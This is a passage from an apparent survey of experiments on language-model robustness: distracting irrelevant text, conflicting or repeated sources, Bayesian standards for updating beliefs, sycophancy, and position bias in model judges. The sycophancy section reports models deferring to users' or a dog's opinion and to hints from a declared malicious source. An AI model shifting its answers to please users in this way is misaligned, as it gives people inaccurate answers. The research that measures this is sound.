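A distractor can lower the score for at least three reasons, and many experiments do not separate them. In the earlier question about the 14:40 train and its 95-minute trip, adding ten pages of a novel would make the prompt longer. Adding the times of three other trains would add little length, but those times would closely resemble the facts the model needs. A remark that the 14:40 ran ten minutes late last Tuesday would suggest that delays matter, so a sensible reader might allow for a delay.

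Each cause needs its own comparison. A tester can measure the effect of length by varying the amount of neutral text, and the effect of resemblance by comparing related and unrelated text of the same length. To test for a false hint, the tester can warn the model that some of the information may be irrelevant, or remove distractors that a reasonable person might use.

### One extra sentence

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and made many versions of each by adding one irrelevant sentence. They used templates to write the sentences and checked by hand that the answers stayed the same. The resulting benchmark, GSM-IC, has 58,052 items, of which they used 4,000.

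In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts Maria two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The added sentence is about Maria's neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. Given this version, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 answered $96, as if a bar lasted one month. When told to break the problem into smaller questions first, it used the neighbour's 10 months in its calculation and answered $960.

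When the model reasoned step by step, its accuracy fell from 95.0% on the original problems to 72.4% after Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence. Distraction probably doesn't explain the whole drop. They had kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, and the model's accuracy on GSM8K problems in general was only about 60%. It had probably solved some of the chosen problems by luck, so even a harmless paraphrase might have lowered its score.

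Comparing kinds of added sentence avoids this difficulty because all the problems compared have been edited. It also keeps the added length nearly constant.

| Added sentence | Accuracy if it resembles the problem | Accuracy if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 63.1% | 80.7% |
| People's names | 68.3% | 76.6% |
| Size of the number | 70.2% | 74.6% |

An irrelevant sentence on the problem's own topic therefore lowered the model's score by about 18 points more than one on an unrelated topic, such as somebody's shoe size. The sentence's resemblance to the problem clearly mattered for this model, and its topic mattered more than its numbers.

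Shi and colleagues also report that the model solved every version of only 6% of the problems, where each version adds a different sentence. Each problem had about 40 versions, so a model with an independent 95% chance of solving each one would solve every version of about 13% of the problems.

### The small kiwis

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024). They gave models mathematics problems containing "no-op" statements, which seem relevant but require no operation. In their example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The question is how many kiwis he has.

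The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, where 88 is Sunday's harvest (2 × 44). Five of Sunday's kiwis were small but still count toward the total. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted them and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply in every model they tested, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini and from 94.9% to 63.0% for GPT-4o.

"GSM-Symbolic" concludes that the models match problems to patterns in their training data rather than reasoning formally. The models subtracted when they met a phrase like "but five of them", as most school problems require, and they tended to multiply whenever a problem mentioned a discount.

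A personal blog post, *The grice that damned LLMs* (2024), offered another explanation for the kiwi item within days of the paper's publication. It argues that if a friend asked this question in conversation, the listener would assume the size of the kiwis was relevant, perhaps because small ones do not count. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, whose maxims of conversation include being relevant. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) discusses this maxim alongside a related principle from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, that a listener may presume a remark is worth the effort of processing it. On this view, a model that subtracts five has misjudged the speaker's intention, but its reasoning may be sound.

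### A rerun with audited items

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this objection on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its no-op items, so Opus wrote 945 new ones. GPT-5.5 judged the added statement irrelevant in only 117 of them, including one that mentions a 15% discount on orders larger than the one in the question. Among the rejected items is one where three of a player's baskets turned out on review to be worth two points each rather than three, which plausibly changes his total.

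On the unfiltered items, the accuracy loss was almost the same as Apple had reported. On the 117 audited items, it was between 0 and 2 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. With so few items and accuracy near 95%, each score has a 95% interval of about ±4 points, which is narrow enough to rule out a 30-point loss but not a small one.

The post's results suggest that Apple's findings had more to do with the test items than with the age of the models, although the post describes the findings as out of date. It tested the version of GPT-4o that was current when the Apple paper appeared, and that model lost almost no accuracy on the audited items.

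If language models share a tendency to treat irrelevant remarks as relevant, a model auditing the items will call those remarks ambiguous and remove the items that expose the tendency. Two of the published rejected items support this worry. One mentions last month's sale price and the other mentions the weight of a bag last season, and many people would ignore both. A second auditor, Opus, agreed only weakly with GPT-5.5 (a kappa of 0.32). One kept 36% of the items and the other kept 12%. The loss was indistinguishable from zero under either audit, so the result does not depend on the stricter filter.

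The rerun greatly weakens the no-op items as evidence that models cannot reason. It can't show how many of Apple's original items were ambiguous, and the surest way to find out would be to have people answer them.

### When the prompt says that some text is irrelevant

Other experiments address the objection that a model may reasonably assume all the text in a problem is relevant. Shi and colleagues added an instruction to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information". Accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.8%, which recovered about a quarter of the loss caused by the irrelevant text. The same instruction also recovered about a quarter of the loss for text-davinci-003, a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Its accuracy rose from 68.4% to 71.3%, compared with 80.0% on the original problems. Some errors therefore seem to come from a mistaken assumption of relevance that an instruction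 can correct, but most do not, at least in models from 2022.

Mirzadeh and colleagues instead gave models solved examples. In their first experiment, the eight examples were versions of the same question without the no-op statement. The models they had focused on improved little, although some weaker ones did much better. This is a poor test of the relevance objection, because a remark that appears only in the last version looks more deliberate. In their second, better experiment, the eight examples came from different questions, and each contained a no-op statement that the solution ignored. Llama-3-8B did no better than before and Phi-3 did slightly worse. The relevance objection can't easily explain these failures, because the examples made it clear that such statements should be ignored, but both models are small.

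A third approach is to generate problems from a formal structure. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built arithmetic problems from graphs of quantities and inserted distractors at chosen points. The distractors affected both which reasoning steps the models chose and how accurately they did the arithmetic. Mistaking a distractor for a relevant fact could explain the wrong steps but not the less accurate arithmetic, which suggests that distractors also interfere with the calculation itself.

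The objection also depends on who supplied the text. A person who mentions small kiwis has chosen to mention them, but no one has picked out the hundred documents that a search program returns, and users know that many of them will be useless. A model that works with search results needs to expect this too.

### Random documents, old chats and hard distractors

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested distractors of this second kind on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, draws on 11 datasets that cover questions about retrieved documents, reasoning, alignment (here, social bias and statements about the model's own nature and survival) and the use of software tools. Seven reasoning models answered 2,766 questions in four conditions:

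- **No distractor.** The model receives the ordinary prompt.
- **Random documents.** Each question comes with 100 documents sampled from another dataset.
- **Random chats.** Each question comes with 20 unrelated conversations between users and chatbots.
- **Hard distractors.** The text looks relevant but contributes nothing to the answer. For the questions about retrieved documents, Lee and colleagues used misleading passages that came with the datasets. For most other tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them.

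The published averages are harmonic means, which divide the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, so one score near zero can greatly lower the average. The paper's headline loss of 80% is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model whose harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard distractors. Much of that fall comes from one dataset of customer-service tasks, where the model's score dropped from 10.2% to 0.8%. Without that dataset, the harmonic mean would have fallen by 51%.

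The table gives ordinary averages over the 11 datasets, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chats | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 67.3 | 60.8 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 63.5 | 54.4 | 53.8 | 40.5 |
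| Qwen3-4B | 62.7 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 40.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 |

Losses on this measure were smaller but still large. Random documents lowered scores by 6 to 14 points, random chats by 10 to 14, and hard distractors by 16 to 23. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score without distractors but the largest loss with hard ones, so a high score on clean prompts does not guarantee stability. In a separate test of Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, larger models were generally more robust, but the two largest were almost equal.

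The random documents are the best evidence against the relevance objection, because hardly anyone would expect a hundred unrelated articles to bear on a physics question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, they lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.4% to 72.0%. The random chats are weaker evidence, because a chatbot normally should take earlier messages into account, and in a customer-service task it may reasonably treat an old conversation as part of the current one. Gemini's score on the retail version of that task fell from 74.8% to 40.0% with random chats, but only to 70.4% with random documents.

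Hard distractors are the most open to the objection. Lee and colleagues had a model check that each one neither changed the correct answer nor gave it away, which removed only 2.7% of the items. In *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, two auditors applied a stricter test, whether a reasonable solver might use the added text, and one removed 64% of the items and the other 88%. The two sets of distractors differ, but some of NoisyBench's hard distractors would probably fail the stricter test.

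The paper wrongly cites two falls in score on BBQ, a test of social bias, as evidence that random text is enough to produce misaligned behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0% to 60.5% and DeepSeek-R1 from 93.0% to 33.7%, but in the paper's own results both falls come from the hard distractors, which Gemini had written to resemble the theme of each question. With random text, Gemini scored at least 84% on BBQ and DeepSeek-R1 at least 85%. Random chats did lower some of the other alignment scores considerably.

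### Longer reasoning about similar text

Lee and colleagues also measured how similar each distractor was to its question. They used a program to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, compared the lists, and sorted the question-distractor pairs into five groups from least to most similar. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer chains of reasoning. Lee and colleagues suggest that models use the extra reasoning to check whether the distractor is useful, and sometimes wrongly treat it as useful.

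*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) added distractors, which are superficially related details, to very simple questions. In one question, you have a cat and a dog, and the distractor is a 46% probability that they have certain weights. Adding more distractors made models reason for longer and answer less accurately.

The trend in NoisyBench can't be attributed to similarity alone. Its five groups mix all three kinds of distractor, and the most similar group presumably consists mostly of hard distractors, which also differ from random documents in other ways. Comparing more and less similar texts within the hard distractors would better isolate the effect of similarity.

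Length may also be a confound, since most of the distractors are longer than 12,000 tokens. Lee and colleagues reply that the models did not write longer answers when the distractors were longer. This shows that distractor length did not cause the extra reasoning, but it could still have affected accuracy. In a more helpful experiment, they combined different kinds of distractor while keeping the total length constant. The mixtures did more harm than any single kind, and the results were worst when all three kinds were present, so the content of the added text matters even when its length is fixed.

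### Length by itself

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) varied prompt length while keeping the task the same. Chroma sells retrieval software that selects relevant passages so that customers can send shorter prompts, and it therefore stands to gain from evidence that long prompts work badly. But it published the code for its experiments, which allows others to check them.

The main experiments hide one sentence (the "needle") in a long collection of essays or scientific papers and ask a question that only this sentence answers. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, with eight text lengths and eleven needle positions. Accuracy fell as the text grew longer, and it fell faster when the needle was less similar in meaning to the question. The better models could answer even those questions when the text was short, so the questions themselves were not too hard.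 The needle's position made no notable difference.

Chroma uses "distractor" only for text that is related to the hidden sentence but doesn't answer the question. In one test, the model must find the best writing advice the speaker got from a college classmate, and the distractors contain advice from a professor or the classmate's worst advice. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm grew with the length of the surrounding text. When they failed, Claude models often reported finding no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

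All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. Shuffling doesn't change the text's words or length, so length alone can't explain why surrounding text hurts performance. The researchers do not know why coherent text is more harmful.

A more realistic test used 306 questions about long chat histories. The full histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, and versions cut down to the relevant parts averaged about 300. Every model did much better on the short versions, even when it could reason before answering. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly answered that the history did not give the dates it needed. The comparison shows how much irrelevant history can hurt performance in practice, but it does not separate the effects of length, having to find the facts, and the misleading passages in some histories.

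*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and programming, using prompts well below the maximum length that the models' developers claim. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the prompts grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly. It also fell similarly when the evidence came directly before the question, so the models did not have to search for it. A model may therefore use a fact less well in a long prompt than in a short one, even if it can quote the fact.

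This makes the losses from random documents in NoisyBench harder to interpret. A hundred documents of any kind make the prompt much longer, so the losses may have little to do with what the documents contain. GSM-IC adds only a single sentence to each problem, which barely changes the length, so its losses must come from the sentence's content.

Related text can also help. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of", which the model tended to complete with "love" or "football". When a sentence about Russia and the Russian language came first, the leading completions were about Spanish. The added sentence made clear what sort of answer was wanted without containing the answer. Unrelated or random text slightly lowered the score of the correct word in most of the models. Related text seems to hurt when it contains a rival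 answer or a number to calculate with, and it can help when the question is vague.

### Distractors in images

Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, tested four open models that read both images and text and have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Adding irrelevant objects to photographs, extra figures to geometry problems, or words to the images lowered accuracy without making the reasoning much longer. Distracting sentences in the written question lowered accuracy and made the reasoning longer, as in the text-only studies.

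Resemblance also had a different effect in images. In the photographs, objects associated with another answer did the most harm, while objects associated with the correct answer, such as a bird cage beside a bird, did little. In the geometry problems, the most harmful addition was an unrelated table.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, added true but irrelevant information to 506 images, and people checked that the correct answers had not changed. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 69.2% and GPT-5's from 81.6% to 78.1%, though chance could account for much of GPT-5's loss. A more consistent result was that models trained to reason at length lost more accuracy than the original models of the same design. Qwen2.5-VL lost 6.3 points, while five reasoning versions of it lost between 8.1 and 12.8. Qwen3-VL lost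 1.2 points and its reasoning version lost 4.0. Blurred or noisy images affected the reasoning versions about as much as the original models, so the extra loss probably comes from how the reasoning versions select evidence rather than how well they perceive it.

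## Experiments that add conflicting information

Contradictory text, unlike irrelevant text, is evidence about the answer. Researchers use the term knowledge conflict for a disagreement between the prompt and what the model learned in training, or between parts of the prompt. For example, a retrieved article may give a different year for a battle from the one the model learned, or two search results may place a company's headquarters in different cities. A user may also write that a blood test was abnormal when the laboratory report in the prompt shows it was normal.

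An unchanged answer is not always right in such cases, so testers need a standard that specifies how far the model should move.

### How far a contrary report should move a reader

Bayes' rule supplies that standard, and it is easiest to apply with odds. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a statement is true, which is odds of 9 to 1. It then reads a report that the statement is false, from a source that is right 80% of the time whether the truth is yes or no. Such a source is four times as likely to report "false" when the statement is false (80%) as when it is true (20%), so the odds fall by a factor of four:

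9/1 × 1/4 = 9/4, which is a probability of 69%

A second, independent report of the same quality divides the odds by four again, to 9/16, which is a probability of 36%. The model should therefore keep its answer with less confidence after the first report and change it after the second. A flip rate would count this justified change as instability and fail to detect a model that ignored the first report.

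A copy of the first report should change nothing, because someone can copy a false report as easily as a true one. The order of independent reports should not matter either, since multiplying by the same factors in another order gives the same product. (If the fact itself can change, a newer report deserves more weight, but because of its date and not its place in the prompt.)

Many real reports are neither copies nor fully independent. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) derives how a Bayesian should update on several reports from a source whose reliability is uncertain. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that the source is an expert who is right 95% of the time and a one-third chance that it is only guessing. The source is then right 80% of the time on average, so its first contrary report should lower the model's confidence from 90% to 69%. A second report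 from the same source, based on a fresh observation, should lower it only to about 53%, because both reports carry no information if the source is guessing.

How much a model should change its answer in response to conflicting information depends on how reliable the source is, which many experiments do not specify. Tests that only copy or reorder the information avoid this problem because the answer should not change, however reliable the source is.

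### A document against what the model learned

Early studies mostly recorded which of the conflicting claims a model adopted. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, credit Xie and colleagues' *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) with finding that models prefer documents that match their learned knowledge and tend to follow the majority of documents. Both tendencies can be rational, because a claim that fits well-founded knowledge is more likely to be true and several independent sources are better evidence than one.

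In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou looked at questions where either the model's own answer or the document in the prompt was right, but not both.

| Model | Followed the document when it was wrong | Followed the document when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

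All five models followed correct documents more often than incorrect ones. Claude Opus looks best, but we can't use Bayes' rule to judge whether it followed documents too often or too rarely without knowing how often the documents are right. If they were right in more than about 86% of such conflicts, a model that always followed the document would answer more questions correctly than Claude Opus did. For GPT-4o, the break-even point is about 77%.

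### Advice with a stated accuracy

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London ran an experiment very close to the worked example. They put 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities to Gemma 3 12B. They estimated the model's confidence from the probabilities of its answers, rescaled to match how often it was right. They then told Gemma that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had given the opposite answer or the same one. This other model was fictitious. In some runs they hid Gemma's original answer from it.

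When the original answer was hidden, opposing advice changed the model's confidence by 2.58 times the Bayesian amount, and agreeing advice by 1.095 times. At the higher rate, one report in the worked example would lower confidence from 90% to about 36%, the level it should reach after two reports. This ratio can become very large when the Bayesian change is close to zero, as it is for an adviser barely better than chance, so 2.58 may exaggerate the typical error. But the model's final confidence was also 30 points below the Bayesian value on average, and a near-zero Bayesian change does not inflate that measure.

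A Bayesian reader should change its answer when the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence in that answer. Kumaran and colleagues report the confidence at which Gemma 3 12B changed half of its answers, which can be compared directly with the adviser's accuracy.

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence at which half the answers should change | Confidence at which half did change |
|---|---|---|
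| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

With two options, an adviser that is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin toss, but the model treated it as if it were 77% accurate.

The model was less likely to change its answer when it could see that answer. It did so after opposing advice in 39.2% of cases, compared with 85.0% when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer raised its confidence by about 21 points even when the adviser's answer was blanked out. The model's earlier answer is not new evidence, so this is the same mistake as treating a copy as additional evidence. It partly offset the model's tendency to give opposing advice too much weight, and after such advice the model's confidence was on average only 9 points too high. In an ordinary chat, where earlier answers stay visible, a model could therefore appear to weigh advice reasonably well because these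 two errors offset each other. GPT-4o also gave opposing advice too much weight, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all.

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) varied the stated accuracy more widely, using four-option MMLU questions. They ran two small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, hundreds of times per question to estimate how often each chose a particular option. They then added a hint that a predictor favoured that option, and varied the predictor's stated accuracy from 0% to 100%.

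They measured the change in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If the predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, the Bayesian change is

log(3r / (1 − r))

This is zero at r = 25%, where the predictor is only guessing, and negative below that. It rises by 5.89 between stated accuracies of 5% and 95%, while the observed change rose by 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma. Both models moved towards the hinted option even when the predictor's stated accuracy was 0%.

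When a professor said the answer was not X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma, so the models could move away from an option in response to a hint. But they did not move away from an option suggested by a source with a low stated accuracy. Gemma 3 12B responded much more to the stated accuracy in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, so the weak response may be a limitation of very small models. All three models still gave weight to advice that carried no information.

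### Documents from more and less credible sources

Schuster and colleagues tested how a named source affects which of two conflicting documents a language model follows. They gave 13 open-weight models 7,440 pairs of tables, each pair differing in one fact, such as a person's date of birth. The tables described fictional people, places and organisations, so the models had no other information for choosing between them. They compared the probability that each model gave each answer with and without a named source, and presented every pair in both orders.

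The models generally trusted government bodies most, then newspapers, and then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. This ranking seems sensible, but the sources were invented and had no track record, so we cannot use Bayes' rule to work out how strong the preferences should have been.

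Most of the models also rarely chose the option that the question could not be answered. When neither table had a source, there was no basis for choosing between them, yet OLMo-2 32B gave that option a probability of 0.2%, compared with 59.4% for Qwen2.5-32B.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, asked whether models check the evidence that a source offers. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, read a workplace discussion in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure, and then gave their own estimate. The researchers calculated how far the model moved towards one chosen source:

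(model's estimate − average of the others) / (source's estimate − average of the others)

If the other sources average 82%, the chosen source gives 49% and the model answers 60%, the result is 0.67. A result of 0 means the model ignored the chosen source, and 1 means it adopted that source's figure.

Some versions backed the source's estimate with impossible statistics. One gave a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide for a survey of 2,400 customers, when a sample of that size would give one about 3.5 points wide. Impossible statistics had about 74% of the extra influence that valid ones had. Claude Opus 4.5 identified this flaw every time it was asked to review the claim by itself, but in the discussion it gave the source almost the same weight with impossible statistics (0.67) as with valid ones (0.68).

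Pradhan and Goley did not fix the sources' reliability either, so the right value of the measure is unknown. But an impossible figure should not make a claim more credible than no figure would, so the extra influence should be zero or less.

They also tried warning the models, and conclude that warnings produce blanket scepticism rather than discernment. In their own figures, however, two models became more selective as well as more sceptical when given a checklist of the exact statistical checks. The checklist reduced the weight that GPT-5.4 gave to impossible statistics by 0.22 and to valid ones by 0.04. For Claude Opus 4.5, the reductions were 0.39 and 0.18. Such a checklist requires knowing the flaw in advance.

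In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models a written summary that conflicted with a series of 16 measurements, and asked them to predict whether the next measurement would be high or low. When nothing indicated which source was better, Qwen3 models tended to follow the numbers, while Llama and Mistral models relied more on the text. No reader could have averaged better than 50% in that condition, so the scores show preferences rather than mistakes.

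In other conditions, the prompt gave a reason to prefer one source. The models followed timestamps more consistently than signs of unreliability, which were either a series with half its values missing or a note that the text was based on incomplete or corrupted observations. These signs don't show exactly how reliable a source is, and the eight remaining measurements may still show a clear trend, so it is uncertain how much a Bayesian reader would discount the less reliable source. The models could also rely too much on a forecasting tool that contradicted the measurements. According to the prompt, the tool had analysed the same observations, so its forecast added no new data and should have had little more weight than a copy of them.

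### Repeated reports

Schuster and colleagues showed models two conflicting tables, one from a government body and one from a social media user, and then showed the user's table twice. The copy contained no new information, but it shifted the models' preferences by an average of 30.0 points, and all 13 models came to prefer the user's version.

Two further conditions suggest that the models were responding to repeated text rather than to the number of sources. When the same table appeared twice under the names of two different users, the shift was 33.9 points, hardly more than when one user's table was repeated. When the table appeared once with both users named in its heading, the shift was only 6.2 points, and the models still preferred the government's version. Two users agree in both conditions, so a Bayesian reader should respond to them equally, however reliable the users are. Telling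 the models that repetition should not influence them reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original preference.

A much smaller experiment used summaries of a record instead of exact copies. In *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) wrote 32 synthetic cases, each with an original record that settled a yes-or-no question, such as whether a choir member had authorised a registration. They added zero, one or five copies of a summary that contradicted the record but named it as its source. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, answered each question with the options in both orders, giving 64 answers per condition. The prompts were tested with and without labels giving the type and source of every text.

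The last two columns of the table follow from the published counts of correct answers and of cases where the two option orders disagreed.

| Prompt | Copies | Correct answers (of 64) | Cases right in both orders (of 32) | Cases wrong in both orders (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0 | 45 | 13 | 0 |
| With labels | 1 | 34 | 8 | 6 |
| With labels | 5 | 32 | 4 | 4 |
| Without labels | 0 | 37 | 5 | 0 |
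| Without labels | 1 | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| Without labels | 5 | 28 | 4 | 8 |

A summary derived from a record is not independent evidence, so under Bayes' rule it should not change the beliefs of a reader who knows where it came from. With labels, one copy changed 19 answers compared with no summary and five copies changed 21, so most of the effect came from the first copy. The effect of repetition is clearer without labels, where one copy changed 1 answer and five copies changed 9. However, the model's input did not include the source fields in that version, so there was less reason to discount the summaries.

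The experiment is too small to show much about other models. The cases came from a few templates, and the model was unreliable even without a contradiction, since its answer depended on option order in 19 of the 32 labelled cases and 27 of the unlabelled ones. The summaries also contained a request to use their conclusion, so the model may have been following that request rather than counting evidence. Schuster and colleagues' experiment provides much stronger evidence about repetition.

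### The order of contradictory reports

A document's position has little effect on most newer models when prompts are short and in English, but order matters more when documents contradict each other. In Carletti and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the models were more accurate when the correct source came last, and the improvement was larger for written summaries than for numbers.

*Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) studies text that contradicts images or speech, and includes a text-only control test. In that control, swapping the order of the correct and conflicting text shifted the results by −11.4 to +55.6 percentage points across six combinations, with no consistent direction. In the image tests, the order effect was 89% to 145% of its original size when the models were told to prioritize the image.

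Evidence sometimes has more effect when it appears earlier in a prompt. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed a single piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among neutral passages. Four models, including Qwen3 with and without written reasoning, changed their stated belief more when the evidence came first. Nothing in the prompts contradicted the evidence, so the result may not apply to prompts with conflicting reports.

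Rearranging the same evidence about a fixed fact should have no effect under the Bayesian standard, so all three studies can be compared with that standard without knowing how reliable the sources are. The models were affected by the order, but a user could not correct for this by always placing the best source first or last.

### How much the earlier evidence counts

Two models can hold the same belief and still respond differently to a contradiction, because a belief based on 64 observations should be harder to change than one based on four. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with coin tosses, for which the Bayesian answer can be calculated exactly. Nine open-weight models (8 to 397 billion parameters) received either a full record of the earlier tosses or a summary of the counts, followed by 16 new tosses. The models estimated how often the coin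 would land heads.

Let a be the amount by which the final estimate changes with the share of heads in the old tosses, and S the amount by which it changes with the share in the new ones. The weight of the old evidence, measured in tosses, is

w = 16 × a / S

For a Bayesian reader, w equals the number of old tosses. With 64 old tosses, the models' w ranged from 20 to 53 when they saw the full record and from 9 to 151 when they saw the summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

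These errors would change an estimate substantially. If 48 of the 64 tosses were heads and only 4 of the 16 new ones were, the estimate should fall from 74% to 65%. A model that treated the old evidence as 9 tosses would instead estimate about 44%, and one that treated it as 151 would estimate about 70%. When a reasoning step first wrote the counts into the prompt, the models gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. They then relied on the written count even when it was wrong.

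### A user's belief against the evidence

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Agreement can be reasonable, because a user's belief is evidence to the extent that the user is likely to be right, but a user who only repeats something already in the prompt provides no new evidence.

Guo and colleagues tested a similar situation, in which the user passes on someone else's belief. They added sentences such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" to 800 MMLU questions per model, choosing X regardless of whether it was correct. The dog's opinion raised the log-odds of X by at least 2 in both Qwen and Gemma. That is enough to raise an option's probability from 25% to 71%, a change a Bayesian reader would make only if the source was right at least 71% of the time. A friend's opinion had almost the same effect as the dog's, and a professor's had a larger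 one. In one case, SmolLM3, a third small model, reasoned that "the user is probably not an expert, but their dog is."

A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the log-odds of the hinted option by about 0.44 in both models, although it should make that option less likely. A model might treat a hint as a sign of the user's own view, which would justify some shift toward the hinted option, but this is harder to argue when the hint is described as malicious.

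*BASIL* (2025), by Atwell and colleagues, offers a way to separate sycophancy from reasonable updating by comparing shifts in a model's stated probabilities with those that Bayes' rule would allow. The method does not require the correct answer. Suppose a user's contrary opinion should lower a model's confidence from 90% to 80%. A model that falls to 50% has deferred too much. One that falls only to 88% has deferred too little, so slightly more agreement with the user would bring it closer to 80%. Atwell and colleagues found sycophantic shifts across several models and three tasks. The harm depended on how much a model generally changed its beliefs, and sycophancy significantly increased the error in most of those that already changed them too much.

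## Audits of language models used as judges

A judge model's verdicts can change with the order and wording of its prompt, as any language model's output can. Developers use those verdicts to rank models and to train them by rewarding answers the judge scores highly. An unstable judge can therefore change a model's results even when the model's answers stay the same. Random errors make real differences between models harder to detect, while a consistent bias can put the wrong model first or train a model to match that bias.

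In pairwise judging, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. In pointwise judging, it reads one answer and gives it a score, for example from 1 to 5. Rubric judging adds a list of criteria or a description of what each score means, and can be pairwise or pointwise.

### The swap test

To test a pairwise judge for position bias, the tester shows it answer A and then answer B, repeats the comparison with B first, and counts the pairs on which the preferred answer changes. A judge that picks the first answer both times has chosen A once and B once, so its verdict depended on the order.

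Suppose models X and Y are equally good and a judge compares their answers to 100 questions. On 80 questions it decides by content and picks each model 40 times. On the other 20 it picks whichever answer comes first.

| Order | X wins | Y wins |
|---|---|---|
| X first every time | 60 | 40 |
| Y first every time | 40 | 60 |
| Average of both orders | 50 | 50 |

A tester who always shows X first would conclude that X is clearly better. Judging each pair in both orders gives the correct result, a tie, and reveals the 20 unreliable verdicts. Judging each pair once, in a random order, takes half as many judgements and removes the bias on average, but it doesn't show which verdicts are unreliable.

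Balancing the order can't recover information the judge didn't use. If X deserved to win 75% of the comparisons, it would win 60 of the 80 the judge decides on content but only 10 of the other 20. The balanced result would be 70%, which understates X's lead.

Audits of judges can also fail to control for answer order. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report in *JudgeSense* that they withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because it put the correct answer first in every pairwise item, so a judge that always answered "A" scored the same as a perfect one.

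### Position bias in current judges

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited 21 judges from nine developers at temperature zero, with built-in reasoning switched off. One of their tests used MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers that human experts had compared. They showed the judges each pair in both orders and measured position bias as how far the share of verdicts for the answer shown first was from 50%.

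The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, but some other recent models were much more biased, including GPT-5.4 (0.083) and DeepSeek V3.2 (0.094). Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, so a low score for one model does not mean that a cheaper model from the same family will also score low.

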